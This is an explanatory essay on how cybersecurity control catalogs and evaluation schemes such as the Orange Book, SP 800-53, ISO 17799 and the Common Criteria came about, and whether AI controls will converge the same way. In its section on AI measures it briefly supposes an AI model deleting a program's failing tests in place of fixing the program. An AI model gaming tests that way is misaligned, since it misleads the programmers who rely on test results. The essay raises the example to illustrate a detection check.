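# How long cybersecurity took to agree on standard controls, and whether AI will follow

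## What is a security control, and what would it mean for a field to agree on controls?

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and the information they hold from theft, tampering and disruption. Organisations usually pick their protections from published lists, and the best-known lists now give much the same advice, such as installing updates, keeping backups and limiting administrator access. The lists took decades to become this similar, and most of the evidence that the advice works came afterwards. Companies and governments are now drawing up comparable lists for artificial intelligence (AI), with measures to stop people from using AI models to do harm and to make the models do what their developers intend. Whether the AI field will also agree on its controls depends partly on what counts as agreement, since a field can agree in several ways, and not always at the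 same time.

### Controls, catalogs, baselines and overlays

A security control is a safeguard that a system or an organisation should have. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes one of the standard reference works on controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, which it last overhauled in 2020. It defines security controls as safeguards that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. This means that outsiders can't read the data, nobody can alter it unnoticed, and the system works when people need it.

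A control can be a piece of technology, a physical safeguard such as a lock on the server room door, or a rule, such as one requiring two people to approve every large payment. Some controls help without stopping an attack. A backup, for example, lets the victim restore what an intruder destroyed. *Revisiting Past Cyber Security Recommendations*, a 2024 history of the subject by Schulze and Silomon, lists controls that prevent, detect, correct or deter, plus "compensating" ones that stand in for a safeguard the organisation can't use.

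A control catalog is a published, numbered list of controls from which organisations select. NIST's catalog, which practitioners call SP 800-53, has 20 families of controls, from access control to supply chain risk. A typical entry is AU-4, which requires an organisation to set aside enough storage for its audit records (the log of who did what on a system). The entry has a blank where the organisation writes in its own requirements for keeping records. An optional "enhancement" below the main text gives a stronger or more specific version of the control. For AU-4, this means copying the records to a different machine. The controls are not numbered in order of importance. US federal agencies must use the catalog, and NIST encourages everyone else to consider it.

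The catalog also keeps changing. NIST says a minor release in August 2025 added one control and two enhancements. Proposed changes go through public review, which the agency describes as a way to build consensus.

Not every system needs every control, so NIST also publishes baselines, which are subsets of a catalog that serve as starting points for systems at a given level of risk. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* has three for security (low, moderate and high), and an agency picks one according to how much damage a failure of the system could do. The agency then tailors the baseline by dropping controls that don't apply, adding others and filling in details the controls leave blank. In 2020 NIST moved the baselines out of the catalog, and in a post announcing the change, *The Next Generation Security and Privacy Controls*, it invited organisations outside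 the federal government to write their own. Two organisations can therefore share a catalog and still disagree a good deal about which controls they need.

Every baseline rests on assumptions about the systems it is for. NIST's baselines assume, among other things, that the systems are networked, are general-purpose and have more than one user. When such assumptions fail for a whole class of systems, the people who run those systems can write an overlay, a set of changes and additions that fits a baseline to a particular kind of system or use. Industrial control systems, the computers that run power plants and factories, have one. A plausible reason is that restarting a turbine's controller to install an update may mean losing a day's production, while restarting an office laptop takes ten minutes. NIST also cautions that if several groups write widely different overlays on the same topic,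 the result may do more harm than good, which matters for any young field.

Controls, catalogs, baselines and overlays all concern what an organisation does with its systems. In product evaluation, by contrast, an official or accredited evaluator examines a product against published criteria, usually before anyone has installed it. A company that buys an evaluated firewall (a device that filters network traffic) learns something about the firewall as tested. If the company then gives the firewall's password to forty employees, it loses most of the protection, even though the certificate remains valid.

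### One control in three lists

Least privilege is about as uncontroversial as controls get. It means giving each user and program only the access it needs. A payroll clerk can open the salary file but can't install software, and a web browser can't rewrite the operating system. This matters because an attacker who takes over an account gains whatever powers the account had. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit that publishes another well-known list of controls, gives the example of an administrator who opens an infected email attachment, which lets the attacker go on to attack other machines on the network.

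SP 800-53 lists this control as AC-6. It calls for "allowing only authorized accesses for users (or processes acting on behalf of users)", and only when their assigned tasks require them. The control has ten enhancements, including logging the use of special privileges and periodically reviewing who still needs them.

Standards Australia's *AS/NZS ISO/IEC 27002:2022* (2022) describes ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard, as a reference set of generic controls with guidance on carrying them out. The standard's nearest equivalent is control 8.2, which High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 8.2 Privileged Access Rights* quotes in full: "The allocation and use of privileged access rights should be restricted and managed." This wording is very general, but the guidance under it is more specific. The Art of Service's *ISO 27002:2022 8.2* summarises that guidance as granting competent people the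 minimum rights their role requires, as the need arises.

The CIS Controls are the most concrete of the three. Under Safeguard 5.4, organisations should restrict administrator privileges to dedicated accounts, and administrators should read email and browse the internet from an ordinary account (*Restrict Administrator Privileges to Dedicated Administrator Accounts*, copy at myctrl.tools).

Any security specialist would recognise the same idea in AC-6, ISO's 8.2 and CIS 5.4, but their requirements differ. AC-6 applies to every user, including the payroll clerk, while ISO's 8.2 applies only to people and programs with special powers. CIS 5.4 requires a particular arrangement of accounts, which an auditor could probably check in an afternoon. A firm with forty administrators that needs only five would satisfy CIS 5.4 if each of the forty had a separate account for administrative work, but it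 would still fail AC-6.

The lists also differ on who should apply these controls. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists AC-6 only in the moderate and high baselines, so a low-risk federal system can start without it. CIS assigns 5.4 to all three of its tiers of organisation, including the tier for the smallest. The Australian government's security manual is closer to CIS. Its control ISM-0445, which Microsoft reproduces in its customer guidance, gives privileged users a dedicated account at all three maturity levels.

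### Three kinds of agreement

A field agrees on the content of controls when independent lists name largely the same ones. Least privilege passes this test, though the wording differs. But lists that share a source will overlap even if their writers didn't reach the same conclusions independently. NIST recounts that in the mid-1990s it based a guide to good practice partly on a 1993 British standard, from which the ISO family also grew. It says it later turned the guide's practices into a checklist, whose controls largely reappeared in the first SP 800-53.

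Agreement on obligation exists when laws, contracts or buyers require the same controls, making them something an organization "must" do rather than "should consider". A private company can find least privilege in the NIST, ISO and CIS lists and still have no legal duty to follow any of them.

Agreement on evidence is the most demanding kind. A field has it when data on real outcomes show which controls reduce harm and specialists accept those data. Getting such data would require something like comparing break-ins at firms that limit administrator rights with break-ins at similar firms that don't.

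Agreement on content, obligation and evidence can each occur without the others, and evidence needn't come first. Suppose one very large customer makes every supplier follow its private list, while specialists go on publishing very different lists. The suppliers then have agreement on obligation without agreement on content. There would be agreement on evidence alone if insurers' claims records convinced every specialist that some cheap measure halves losses, but no catalog or contract mentioned it yet.

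One real case had content and obligation without much evidence. In 1979 the US government had a standard method for estimating computer risk, which multiplied how often something bad would happen by how much it would cost. NIST says its creators knew there were hardly any data on outcomes, so they advised estimating only to an order of magnitude, such as whether a loss was nearer $10,000 or $100,000. Many users ignored the advice and calculated more precisely than their guesses could support.

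NIST calls a control effective when the organisation has implemented it correctly, it operates as intended, and it produces the desired outcome "with respect to meeting the designated security and privacy requirements". An assessor can establish all of that without counting break-ins, so a control can meet this definition without evidence that it prevents them. NIST also says that it drew the new controls of 2020 from the latest data on attacks. Such data show what attackers are doing, which is a good reason to try a control, but they don't show that the control made a difference.

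None of the three kinds of agreement guarantees that organisations will apply a control in practice. Schulze and Silomon trace the principle of least privilege to the 1970s, then cite a 2023 review by US security agencies of the most common mistakes in setting up networks, including government networks. The list included poor separation of user and administrator rights, so some of the organisations with the clearest duty to limit those rights had not done so.

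### How to measure overlap, and how the numbers mislead

Agreement on content is the easiest of the three to quantify. For example, if list A has 20 controls, list B has 30, and a reader finds 15 one-to-one matches, then B covers 75% of A (15 of 20), and A covers 50% of B (15 of 30).

Both figures describe the same 15 pairs. The publisher of B can truthfully say that B contains three quarters of A, but a firm that has carried out everything in A still has half of B to do. A percentage of overlap therefore means little unless readers know which list is the denominator.

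Real lists of controls don't match up so neatly. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27002:2022* matches NIST's AC-6 to five ISO controls. It also matches one of those five, 8.2, to NIST's controls on account management and on separation of duties. This could be one match, five or seven, depending on whether one counts NIST entries, ISO entries or the links between them, and the percentages change with that choice.

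A worse problem is that a match can mean different things. Specialists call a table of matches a mapping or a crosswalk. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, note that many mappings record only that two controls are related, and leave readers to guess how. One remedy they describe is to label each pair with a relationship from set theory. Control A may equal control B, be a subset of it (B contains everything in A and more), be a superset of it, only intersect with it, or have no relationship to it.

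This makes a large difference to the arithmetic. Suppose that someone goes back over the 15 pairs with these categories in hand and finds that only six are equal:

| Relation of A's control to B's | Pairs | Doing B's control also satisfies A's | Doing A's control also satisfies B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Subset | 4 | Yes | No |
| Superset | 3 | No | Yes |
| Intersects | 2 | No | No |

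The lists haven't changed, but a firm that has done all of B can now be sure of only 10 of A's 20 controls, or 50% instead of 75%. A firm that has done all of A can be sure of only 9 of B's 30, or 30% instead of 50%.

Two careful people can also fill in that table differently. Scarfone and colleagues compare two sentences about issuing and revoking credentials, each from a different NIST framework. The sentences differ little except that one has "users" where the other has "individuals". They intersect when compared by wording but are equal when compared by meaning, provided that both words refer to the same people in their respective documents. The result also depends on the level of detail. Two catalogs may look nearly identical when compared by chapter headings, since almost any security list has something on access and something on responding to incidents.

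Two organisations can adopt a control with identical text and still do different things, because some controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in. AC-7 in NIST's catalog limits the number of wrong passwords a user may enter in a row, but the organisation chooses the number. One company might choose 3 and another 500, and both could report that they have AC-7. NIST warns organisations that rely on someone else's controls not to assume that two controls are the same because their identifiers are. It gives a similar warning about its own comparison tables: "Do not assume equivalency based solely on relationship tables."

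When a vendor or standards body says its framework "maps to" another, the two could be nearly identical or only loosely similar. To tell which, a reader needs to know which direction the mapping runs, what counted as a match, and how detailed the comparison was. Counting matches also treats every control as equally important, so two lists could match on 15 minor controls but differ on the one that would have stopped an attack.

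### Three groups of AI measures

The lists that organisations now publish for AI mix measures with quite different aims.

Some controls protect the AI system itself, including the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves), the data it learns from or works with, and the tools connected to it, such as an email account or a database. An office applies one such control, least privilege, when it lets its AI assistant read the staff calendar but gives it no access to the company's bank account.

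Misuse controls are meant to stop people from using an AI model to cause harm. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write a message impersonating someone's bank.

Alignment controls are meant to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend, or to detect when it does not. Suppose a programmer asks an AI model to fix a program that fails its tests. The model could delete the tests instead of fixing the program. An automatic check that alerts the programmer whenever a test is deleted is a simple alignment control.

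NIST's definition of a security control fits the office assistant well, because the goal there is to protect a system and its information. It fits the other two cases poorly. The person who wants the fake bank message may be a paying customer with a valid password, and the victim is someone else. In the case of the deleted tests, there may be no attacker. Calling all of these measures "controls" is convenient, but it extends the term beyond NIST's definition, and it makes a single overlap figure more likely to mislead for AI lists than for security lists. Two AI lists might match on nearly everything to do with passwords and stored weights, have nothing in common on alignment, and still overlap by 75%.

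## Why did the first official standard, the Orange Book, fail?

The first official standard for computer security graded products rather than organisations. In August 1983 the US Department of Defense published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a 117-page book soon called the Orange Book after its cover. Government evaluators used it to grade operating systems (the software that runs a computer and shares it among users and programs) from D up to A1. The department expected manufacturers to work towards the higher grades, but few did. By 2014 the US body that had inherited the work no longer thought broad evaluations of operating systems were worth the money.

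The Orange Book failed because the theory behind its upper grades got in users' way, hardly anyone wanted to buy the products, and the evaluations were slow and hard to predict. Two insiders disagree about how much each of these problems mattered. Steven Lipner, who worked on the early military research and reviewed the book while employed by a computer manufacturer, calls the episode a cautionary tale in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). Marvin Schaefer, who became chief scientist of the government's evaluation centre in 1982, defends the book's design in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* but has many complaints about how the centre applied it.

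### Sharing a computer with strangers

Military and intelligence agencies used to keep their computers in locked vaults and run jobs in batches. Time-sharing, which spread in the 1960s, made the vault much less useful. A time-shared computer switches between its users so quickly that each seems to have the machine to themselves. The users may be at terminals miles away, and their files are all on the same machine, with only the operating system to keep them apart.

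Early operating systems did this badly. In 1965 Schaefer joined a company in Santa Monica whose computer served up to 24 people at once. When the computer had no room for a large program, he and a couple of colleagues ran a small one of their own, named CANCER, which took over the operating system and moved other people's programs out of the way. Sometimes this crashed the machine, which the company attributed to college kids having fun.

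The armed forces had more to lose. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command carried mostly unclassified cargo and passengers, but it sometimes used the same aircraft and crews for secret missions. It wanted to handle both kinds of mission on one computer, which people without a security clearance would also use.

In 1967 the Department of Defense set up a task force on the problem under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The task force worked until 1969, and its findings appeared in the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970). Existing technology could protect a system if every user had a clearance and worked at a guarded terminal over protected lines, but not if the system was open to uncleared users, which was bad news for the Airlift Command. The task force wanted the government to appoint a body to certify systems, and it thought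 specialists would have to solve problems case by case for the time being.

Few people outside the defence world could read the Ware Report, as it became known. The Pentagon classified it as Confidential, although a note at the front said that it contained nothing a well-stocked technical library didn't have. Ware explained in a foreword to the 1979 reissue why the Pentagon had classified it: government staff had been involved, which would have made the contents look like official policy. The Pentagon's research agency declassified the report in 1975.

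### The reference monitor

The Air Force still needed its shared computers, so in 1972 it paid for a second panel, with several of the same members. James Anderson and the other panel members set out their findings in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). They worried most about the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes a program to take control of the machine. They estimated that one person could find and exploit a flaw in almost any existing system within a month, for under $3,000.

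Repairs didn't help much. The panel thought that fixing every known flaw would raise the cost of an attack to only about $8,000. One large system had recently needed more than 250 changes after a successful break-in exercise, and the repairs and testing took 10 to 15 person-years. No one could tell when the repairs were finished, because if a team of hired attackers failed to get in, the owner learned only that this particular team had failed. The panel didn't know of any team that had failed.

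Avoiding shared machines was expensive too. The Air Force spent about $347 million a year on computing, and the panel guessed that workarounds, such as buying separate computers for secret work, had raised costs by about 40%. Without them, the Air Force would have spent about $248 million, which is apparently how the panel estimated that $100 million a year was wasted.

The panel's solution was the reference monitor, a checkpoint inside the computer. Whenever a program tries to read, change or run something, the checkpoint looks up whether the user behind the program has permission. The panel set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

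1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It checks every access, with no exceptions.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson showed how an existing system, a Honeywell mainframe, fell short. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a checkpoint of sorts. But to read a file or print a page, the program had to call on the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with the hardware check suspended, so some accesses escaped it. GCOS III wasn't an adequate checkpoint either. Its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely, and it wasn't tamper-proof, since attackers had broken into it several times.

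Anderson and his colleagues concluded that designers had to build security in from the start. They assumed that the government would pay for the research, write a specification and then order the finished systems. Lipner, who was on the panel, was later surprised by how little its report discussed the commercial computer industry, for which the military was one customer among many. The Air Force backed a project to rebuild Multics, a time-sharing system designed with security in mind, around a reference monitor, but the funding collapsed in 1976.

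Soon afterwards the Department of Defense decided instead to publish criteria, leave manufacturers to build the products, and grade the results for free. In 1981 it set up a centre for this work at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service.

### Who decides who may read a file?

Under discretionary access control, users decide who can see their files. A captain who owns a file can let a sergeant read it. Under mandatory access control, the system labels each file, for example as "Secret", and compares the label with the user's clearance, and the captain can't overrule the result.

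The military wanted mandatory control because discretionary control can't stop a dishonest program. Suppose the captain runs a game that an enemy has rigged. The game has all her permissions, so it can copy the contents of her secret file into a file the sergeant may open. This breaks no discretionary rule, since she may read the first file and write to the second. A mandatory system blocks the copy, because it doesn't let a program holding secret data write to a file with a lower label. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, developed the best-known mathematical model of these rules.

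The edition that made the Orange Book binding on the armed forces (Department of Defense, 1985) called for both kinds of control and put particular emphasis on preventing disclosure. That emphasis suited an intelligence agency better than a bank, which, as Schaefer notes, would worry far more about someone altering its transactions than about someone reading them.

### The seven classes

The book had seven classes, and each included the requirements of those below it. A draft from May 1982 also gave examples of products that might qualify:

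| Class | What a product needed | Example in 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; for products that failed to reach a higher class | None |
| C1 | Users log in and can control access to data | Unix |
| C2 | A log that traces security events to individual users | RACF and ACF2, add-ons for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control | GCOS with security added |
| B2 | Mandatory control extended to everything users' programs can reach, and attention to hidden channels | Multics |
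| B3 | Evidence of meeting the reference monitor's requirements | The unfinished rebuild of Multics |
| A1 | A formal, mathematical check that the design fits the security model | SCOMP, a small Honeywell system |

A hidden channel is a way to leak information without writing it to a file. For example, one program could repeatedly fill and empty a disk while another read the changes in free space as a code.

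The centre's staff debated whether to define fixed classes or let manufacturers choose requirements from a menu to suit each product. Roger Schell, an Air Force colonel and the centre's deputy director, opposed the menu. He argued that a purchasing officer could order "B2 or better" but wasn't trained to compare sets of technical features. Schell won, and the centre planned the classes as a progression. Manufacturers would start at C2, then add labels to reach B1, which the staff saw as an introductory form of mandatory access control. They would then move on to B2 and above, the classes that interested the centre most.

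### What did the criteria mean?

The trouble started with the first results. IBM's RACF, which the draft had named as a candidate for C2, received a C1 in 1984 and was the only product ever to get that grade.

Lipner and Schaefer explain this differently. Lipner recalls that people at the time blamed a problem called object reuse. When one user deletes a payroll file and another creates a new file in the same place on the disk, some of the old salaries may still be there unless the system wipes the space first. IBM's engineers thought wiping it would slow the machine down too much. A rival product, ACF2, did include this protection and received its C2 rating at about the same time. Schaefer, who presented the certificate to IBM, recalls that RACF let customers switch off the security log to make the machine run faster. Lipner could find no document that gives the official reason. In both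 accounts, IBM chose speed over a requirement, and the Orange Book was clear enough about at least the object reuse rule.

Many other requirements weren't clear. The later drafts had left out the example products, so the evaluators had to work from the wording alone. In 1985 the centre opened an online forum where they could discuss the wording with manufacturers, and by 2000 it had more than 2,500 entries. In March 1988 a contributor defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". A C2 system had to control access to "named objects", such as files and programs, and one dispute was over whether these included the channels that running programs use to send each other messages. If they did, the manufacturer had to add permission checks and logging to every channel. Another dispute was over how far the login rules applied to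 computer operators, who worked in the machine room and could pick up the tapes by hand.

The book's authors often disagreed about what they had meant, so asking them didn't settle matters. The centre began to treat each interpretation as a precedent, as courts do, and a single one could take from weeks to years. Schaefer says the interpretations always seemed to add requirements, which people called "criteria creep". For C2 and B1, for example, the book required only a little design documentation. By the mid-1980s evaluators wanted much more, and manufacturers were hiring people to write documents that their programmers didn't use.

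The centre also struggled to find good evaluators. People who could build secure systems generally preferred building them to checking someone else's, so the centre and its contractors hired recent graduates, and manufacturers complained that their own developers knew more. Ross Anderson (not the Anderson of the 1972 report) writes in a textbook chapter, *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), that an evaluation took two or three years, which he thinks defeated the purpose of the scheme. The Department of Defense had hoped that a common standard would enlarge the market for secure computers and lower prices, but the evaluated products were always out of date, so the market stayed small and prices high.

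### Few buyers for the upper classes

By 1990 the centre had completed 12 evaluations at C2, some of which covered successive versions of the same product. Three products had reached B1. Multics and SCOMP were the only general-purpose operating systems at B2 or above.

Some manufacturers gave up on secure products for lack of customers, so slow evaluation can't be the whole explanation. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled a high-security system in 1990 because it thought the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, an operating system for personal computers, and then gave it to a security consultancy.

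Government purchasing rules made things worse. When the Air Force asked for a B2 operating system, a purchasing officer rejected the requirement as anticompetitive because only Multics could meet it in time. Other buyers asked for A1 systems when B1 would have been enough. At least one wanted A2, a class that appeared only in drafts and was dropped because nobody knew how to meet it. Schaefer admits that no purchasing officer had reviewed the Orange Book's wording, although the fixed classes were supposed to make their work easier.

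Schaefer couldn't persuade even the director of the centre that ran the scheme, or most of its office chiefs, to use anything on the centre's own list of evaluated systems. This counts against his view that slow evaluations killed the market, because these managers could have used the B2 Multics system that the centre already owned.

### Mandatory control in daily use

Users had reasons to avoid systems with mandatory control, which had already annoyed people when the Pentagon tried ADEPT-50 in the late 1960s. In ADEPT-50, a new file took on the highest classification of any file its author had opened in that session, and only people with access to all of those files could open it. After a few hours' work, an officer could easily produce a report that no colleague could read.

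The Naval Research Laboratory later tested a military email system based on the Bell-LaPadula model. Lipner describes the result as almost unusable, and networked computers were about to make tasks like email common. Some programs also have to break the rule against writing secret data to a lower level, for instance to release a declassified summary. Designers therefore exempted certain "trusted" programs from the rule. Nobody could use the system without these exemptions, but each one weakened the mathematical case that the system was secure.

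Mandatory control did seem to help in one setting, a Pentagon computing centre where programmers with Secret clearances wrote software for analysts who worked on Top Secret data. The jobs there were predictable and the groups of users were well defined. The Orange Book wrongly assumed that the same controls would suit nearly everyone. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers didn't need them and wouldn't use them.

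### "C2 by '92"

In the late 1980s the centre lowered its target and adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy gave federal agencies that handled national security information five years to move to C2 systems. Most manufacturers had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2 anyway, so government customers could hardly buy one that hadn't been evaluated.

The policy did get products evaluated, though late. Lipner's yearly totals add up to 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeats for new versions. Only 30 were finished by the end of 1992, and 17 came in 1994 alone. Sixty of the 76 were at C2 or B1. The totals show agreement on what was required, but because they only count certificates, they don't show whether the requirements reduced break-ins.

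### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

The centre evaluated only US manufacturers' products, so other countries set up their own schemes. Many adopted the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which began in Europe. A company that wanted to sell on both sides of the Atlantic then needed two evaluations. The US government had paid for Orange Book evaluations, but under ITSEC the manufacturer hired a licensed laboratory. Ross Anderson says manufacturers shopped around for the easiest laboratory. In theory a laboratory could lose its licence for cutting corners, but none ever did.

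In 1999 the participating countries agreed to replace both schemes with the Common Criteria, which kept ITSEC's paid laboratories and brought back something close to the menu that Schell had opposed. An evaluator checks each product against a "protection profile", a list of requirements for that type of product, such as a firewall or a smartcard, instead of placing every product on one ladder. This meant that military secrecy rules were no longer forced on everything, but because anyone can propose a profile, companies could write profiles around what their products already did. Ross Anderson mentions a 1999 profile for cash machines whose writers had "elected not to include any security policy".

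International agreement on an evaluation procedure didn't make the products safer. In the late 1990s independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products fared no better than the rest. Lipner cites a 2008 conference presentation for the comparison but gives no figures. Some members of the scheme were questioning the process by 2005, and the members eventually decided that the detailed examinations, with their design documents, had brought no benefit.

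In March 2014 the US branch of the Common Criteria said that broad evaluation of general-purpose operating systems didn't improve security enough to justify its cost. That judgement may matter for AI models, which are general-purpose too. From then on, the US branch would only test specific features against tight specifications. The UK left the Common Criteria in 2019.

### Was it worth doing?

Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good. It led researchers, and some manufacturers, into "blind alleys" such as mandatory security and excessive documentation. The government was also too small a customer to change how the industry built its products.

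The best case for the book is that C2 features are now ordinary. Most major manufacturers sought a C2 rating, and today's operating systems routinely log who did what and let users control access to their files. Lipner accepts that the book may have raised the bar, but he doesn't know whether manufacturers would have added these features anyway. There is some evidence that they would have, because RACF and ACF2 were already on sale when the 1982 draft used them as examples of C2. At that level, the draft was partly describing what customers already bought. The book probably had more influence on details such as wiping reused disk space, which IBM had been unwilling to do.

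Schaefer still thinks that fixed classes were right and that the Common Criteria, with its many profiles, only confuses buyers. He blames vague wording, a careless glossary and a shortage of experienced people. But better editing wouldn't have fixed one problem he describes. KVM, a secure system that let several operating systems share one IBM mainframe, had the structure and the mathematical checks for A1. It would still have received a D because it couldn't track which person was doing what inside each operating system, which even the C classes required. Schaefer regrets that he and his co-authors never wrote down which requirements mattered most. He thinks more A1 products might have reached the market if they had.

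The Department of Defense warned in the Orange Book that even a product with a perfect grade needed separate approval before anyone used it for classified work. Parallel work on how organisations should run their systems led to the catalogs in use today.

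## How did the catalogs used today become standard?

The best-known control catalogs descend from two lists, one British and one American. A group of British companies helped write the British list in 1993, and it became an international standard in 2000 even though several of the largest economies objected. The American list, SP 800-53, came out in 2005, after Congress told NIST to write security standards for federal agencies. Both lists had to get around an older argument about whether different organisations should follow the same list at all.

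### Fixed rules or assessed risk?

According to NIST, security specialists were sharply divided in the 1980s and early 1990s. Some wanted every system to meet a fixed set of requirements, like those the Orange Book set for products. Others wanted each organisation to assess the risk to each of its systems and choose controls to match.

Fixed rules are easier to check, and an organisation can follow them without employing anyone who is good at estimating risk. But rules strict enough for the payroll system are a waste of money on the computer that prints the canteen menu. Many companies preferred to assess risk because the needs of their systems varied so much, but nobody had a good way of doing it.

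In 1978 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees US agencies, ordered them to analyse their risks, although there was no standard method. In 1979 the National Bureau of Standards (NIST's name until 1988) developed a method of multiplying the frequency of a loss by its cost, based on the work of Robert Courtney of IBM. Over the next few years the bureau looked for a method that could become the standard. It found that user satisfaction with every existing method was very low and concluded that it was too early to standardise on any of them.

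That was probably the right decision, since a standard would have tied every agency to a method that its users disliked. Software didn't solve the problem either. In the late 1980s the bureau and the National Security Agency set up a laboratory to study roughly 20 programs that automated risk assessment. The early programs didn't explain their methods well enough for anyone to compare them. Workshops from 1988 to 1994 produced a first framework for managing risk, but participants couldn't agree on whether the programs were worth using.

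### The British code of practice

In 1993 the UK's Department of Trade and Industry, the British Standards Institution (BSI) and seven large companies produced *A Code of Practice for Information Security Management*. The Independent's news report on the launch, *New guidelines to safeguard computer data*, lists Midland Bank, BT, Shell UK and Unilever among the companies. They wanted a code because they had begun to connect their computers to their suppliers' computers, so a virus at one careless supplier could spread to all of its customers. Marks and Spencer, a retailer, had caught a fairly harmless virus that displayed an expletive on its screens. It planned to write the new code into all its suppliers' contracts.

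The code cost £5 and covered physical security as well as software. Covering physical security made sense, because the trade department estimated that British companies lost about £1.1 billion a year to security failures, half of it to disasters such as floods, fires and power cuts.

Ezingeard and Birchall, in *Information Security Standards*, say the department worked with Shell and several major banks because people considered their security techniques highly developed. *Information security management (3)* (1998), an article about the code, points out that finding the most effective controls can be complicated and take a lot of resources, so a shared code could save each firm that work. These are sensible reasons to copy well-run companies, but they aren't evidence that the copied controls reduced losses.

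The code marked some controls as more important than others. BSI's *Information Security* (2002) lists ten "key controls", including virus protection, planning to keep the business running after a disaster, and preventing illegal copying of software. Later editions dropped the label, and short lists of priorities came back years later, mostly from other publishers.

The British government was less keen to use the code itself. In December 1993 a member of parliament asked several departments whether they had written it into their contracts with technology suppliers. In Hansard's *HC Deb 03 December 1993 vol 233 c780W* (1993), the Home Office replied that central government had its own security policy and methods of analysing risk. The code was for commercial organisations and didn't specifically deal with official information. The trade department, which had helped to write the code, was more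 supportive. In Hansard for 7 December 1993, its minister said that a supplier's use of the code would be evidence that it took security seriously, but he didn't say that suppliers had to use it.

The code became a British standard, BS 7799, in February 1995. Ezingeard and Birchall cite a 1996 survey of 1,452 UK organisations in which very few had adopted the standard or intended to.

### The fast-track vote

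Britain offered BS 7799 to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 1996, and its members narrowly turned it down. Some countries that had wanted it used it anyway. Australia and New Zealand published a version with references to their own laws, and the Netherlands started certifying companies in early 1997.

Britain tried again in 1999 with a revised edition. This time it used the fast track, in which members vote on a document already written elsewhere instead of drafting one in committee. The document won the majority it needed in a ballot that closed in August 2000, and it came out that December as ISO/IEC 17799.

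The UK was reportedly the only member of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, to support ISO 17799. CIO's *Guiding Lite*, a magazine article, says the standard had the backing of many small countries but of only one G7 nation. ESJ's *Evaluating the New ISO 17799 Standard* (2005) says the other six voted against it. ESJ got this from Michael Rasmussen, an industry analyst whom CIO also interviewed, so the two articles may not be independent. NIST's *International Standard ISO/IEC 17799:2000 Code of Practice for Information Security Management* (2002), a list of frequently asked questions, gives no vote count and says only that the US strongly favoured the major revision then under way.

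A later vote makes the reported split believable. In November 2000, after the ballot but before publication, the committee responsible for information technology standards met in Tromsø, Norway. Its minutes, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2000), record a motion to suspend publication of the new standard until its inconsistencies with an existing set of ISO guidelines were resolved. Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the US, all G7 members, voted for the motion, as did Brazil and South Korea. The UK and seven smaller countries, including Australia and the Netherlands, voted against it. Four countries abstained, and Italy, the remaining G7 member, doesn't appear in the count. The motion failed by 7 votes to 8, so the standard went ahead.

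National interest probably explains part of the split. According to CIO, Canada, Germany and the US already had their own competing standards, while Australia and the Netherlands had already adopted the British one. But the objections had some merit. SC Media's *ISO 17799* reports complaints that the fast track had left little chance to resolve conflicts with existing standards. In Tromsø the committee, which had just failed to stop one inconsistent standard, unanimously agreed that such standards would confuse users and damage its reputation.

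Other critics thought ISO 17799 was too vague. NIST wrote that it lacked "definitive or specific material on any security topic" and didn't contain enough information for a thorough security review or a certification scheme. Phil Mellinger, head of information security at the financial services company First Data, told CIO that the document outlined what a business should address but wasn't detailed enough for his company.

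Many countries would have accepted the same text as a technical report, which is a form of guidance. Alicia Clay of NIST, who sat on the committee that edited the standard, told CIO that a standard normally sets out what a company "shall" do, and a company conforms by doing it. ISO 17799 set out only what companies "should" do, so strictly speaking nobody could comply with it. Clay thought this was an advantage for American companies, because a more definitive document would have been harder for them to work with. The vagueness may well have helped the standard spread, since a company could adopt it without changing much.

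### c:cure

A company that follows a code of practice may want to prove it to its customers. In February 1998 BSI published a second part of BS 7799 so that auditors had something to check companies against. In April a minister launched a certification scheme called c:cure, which lasted two and a half years.

*Resistance and power in a security certification scheme* (Silva, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) reconstructs what happened to c:cure from documents and interviews with 14 people, most of whom had helped to develop or run the scheme. The trade department spent £1 million on it. Companies could already get an ordinary certificate, for which the government's accreditation service approved the auditing firm but not its individual auditors. Under c:cure, each auditor also had to pass a personal assessment. The department thought that customers would pay extra for the more rigorous certificate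 and that competition between the two would improve quality.

By November 1999 the scheme had certified only 11 auditors, four of them provisionally. One security consultant told the researchers that his interview "descended to farce" when a panel member, who normally audited manufacturers' quality procedures, asked why he hadn't named any of his clients. The consultant's contracts forbade him to name them, and the panel member had never heard of such a restriction.

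Few companies wanted the certificates either. In a 1998 survey of 1,000 organisations, only 25% had heard of BS 7799 and 5% planned to get certified. The former head of the trade department's security policy group recalled a target of 20 to 30 certificates in the first year and 60 in the second. The scheme issued three in 1999 and had issued only ten in total by July 2000. One consultant put the cost to a firm at £3,000 to £5,000, which was hard to justify to top management when an ordinary certificate for the same standard cost less.

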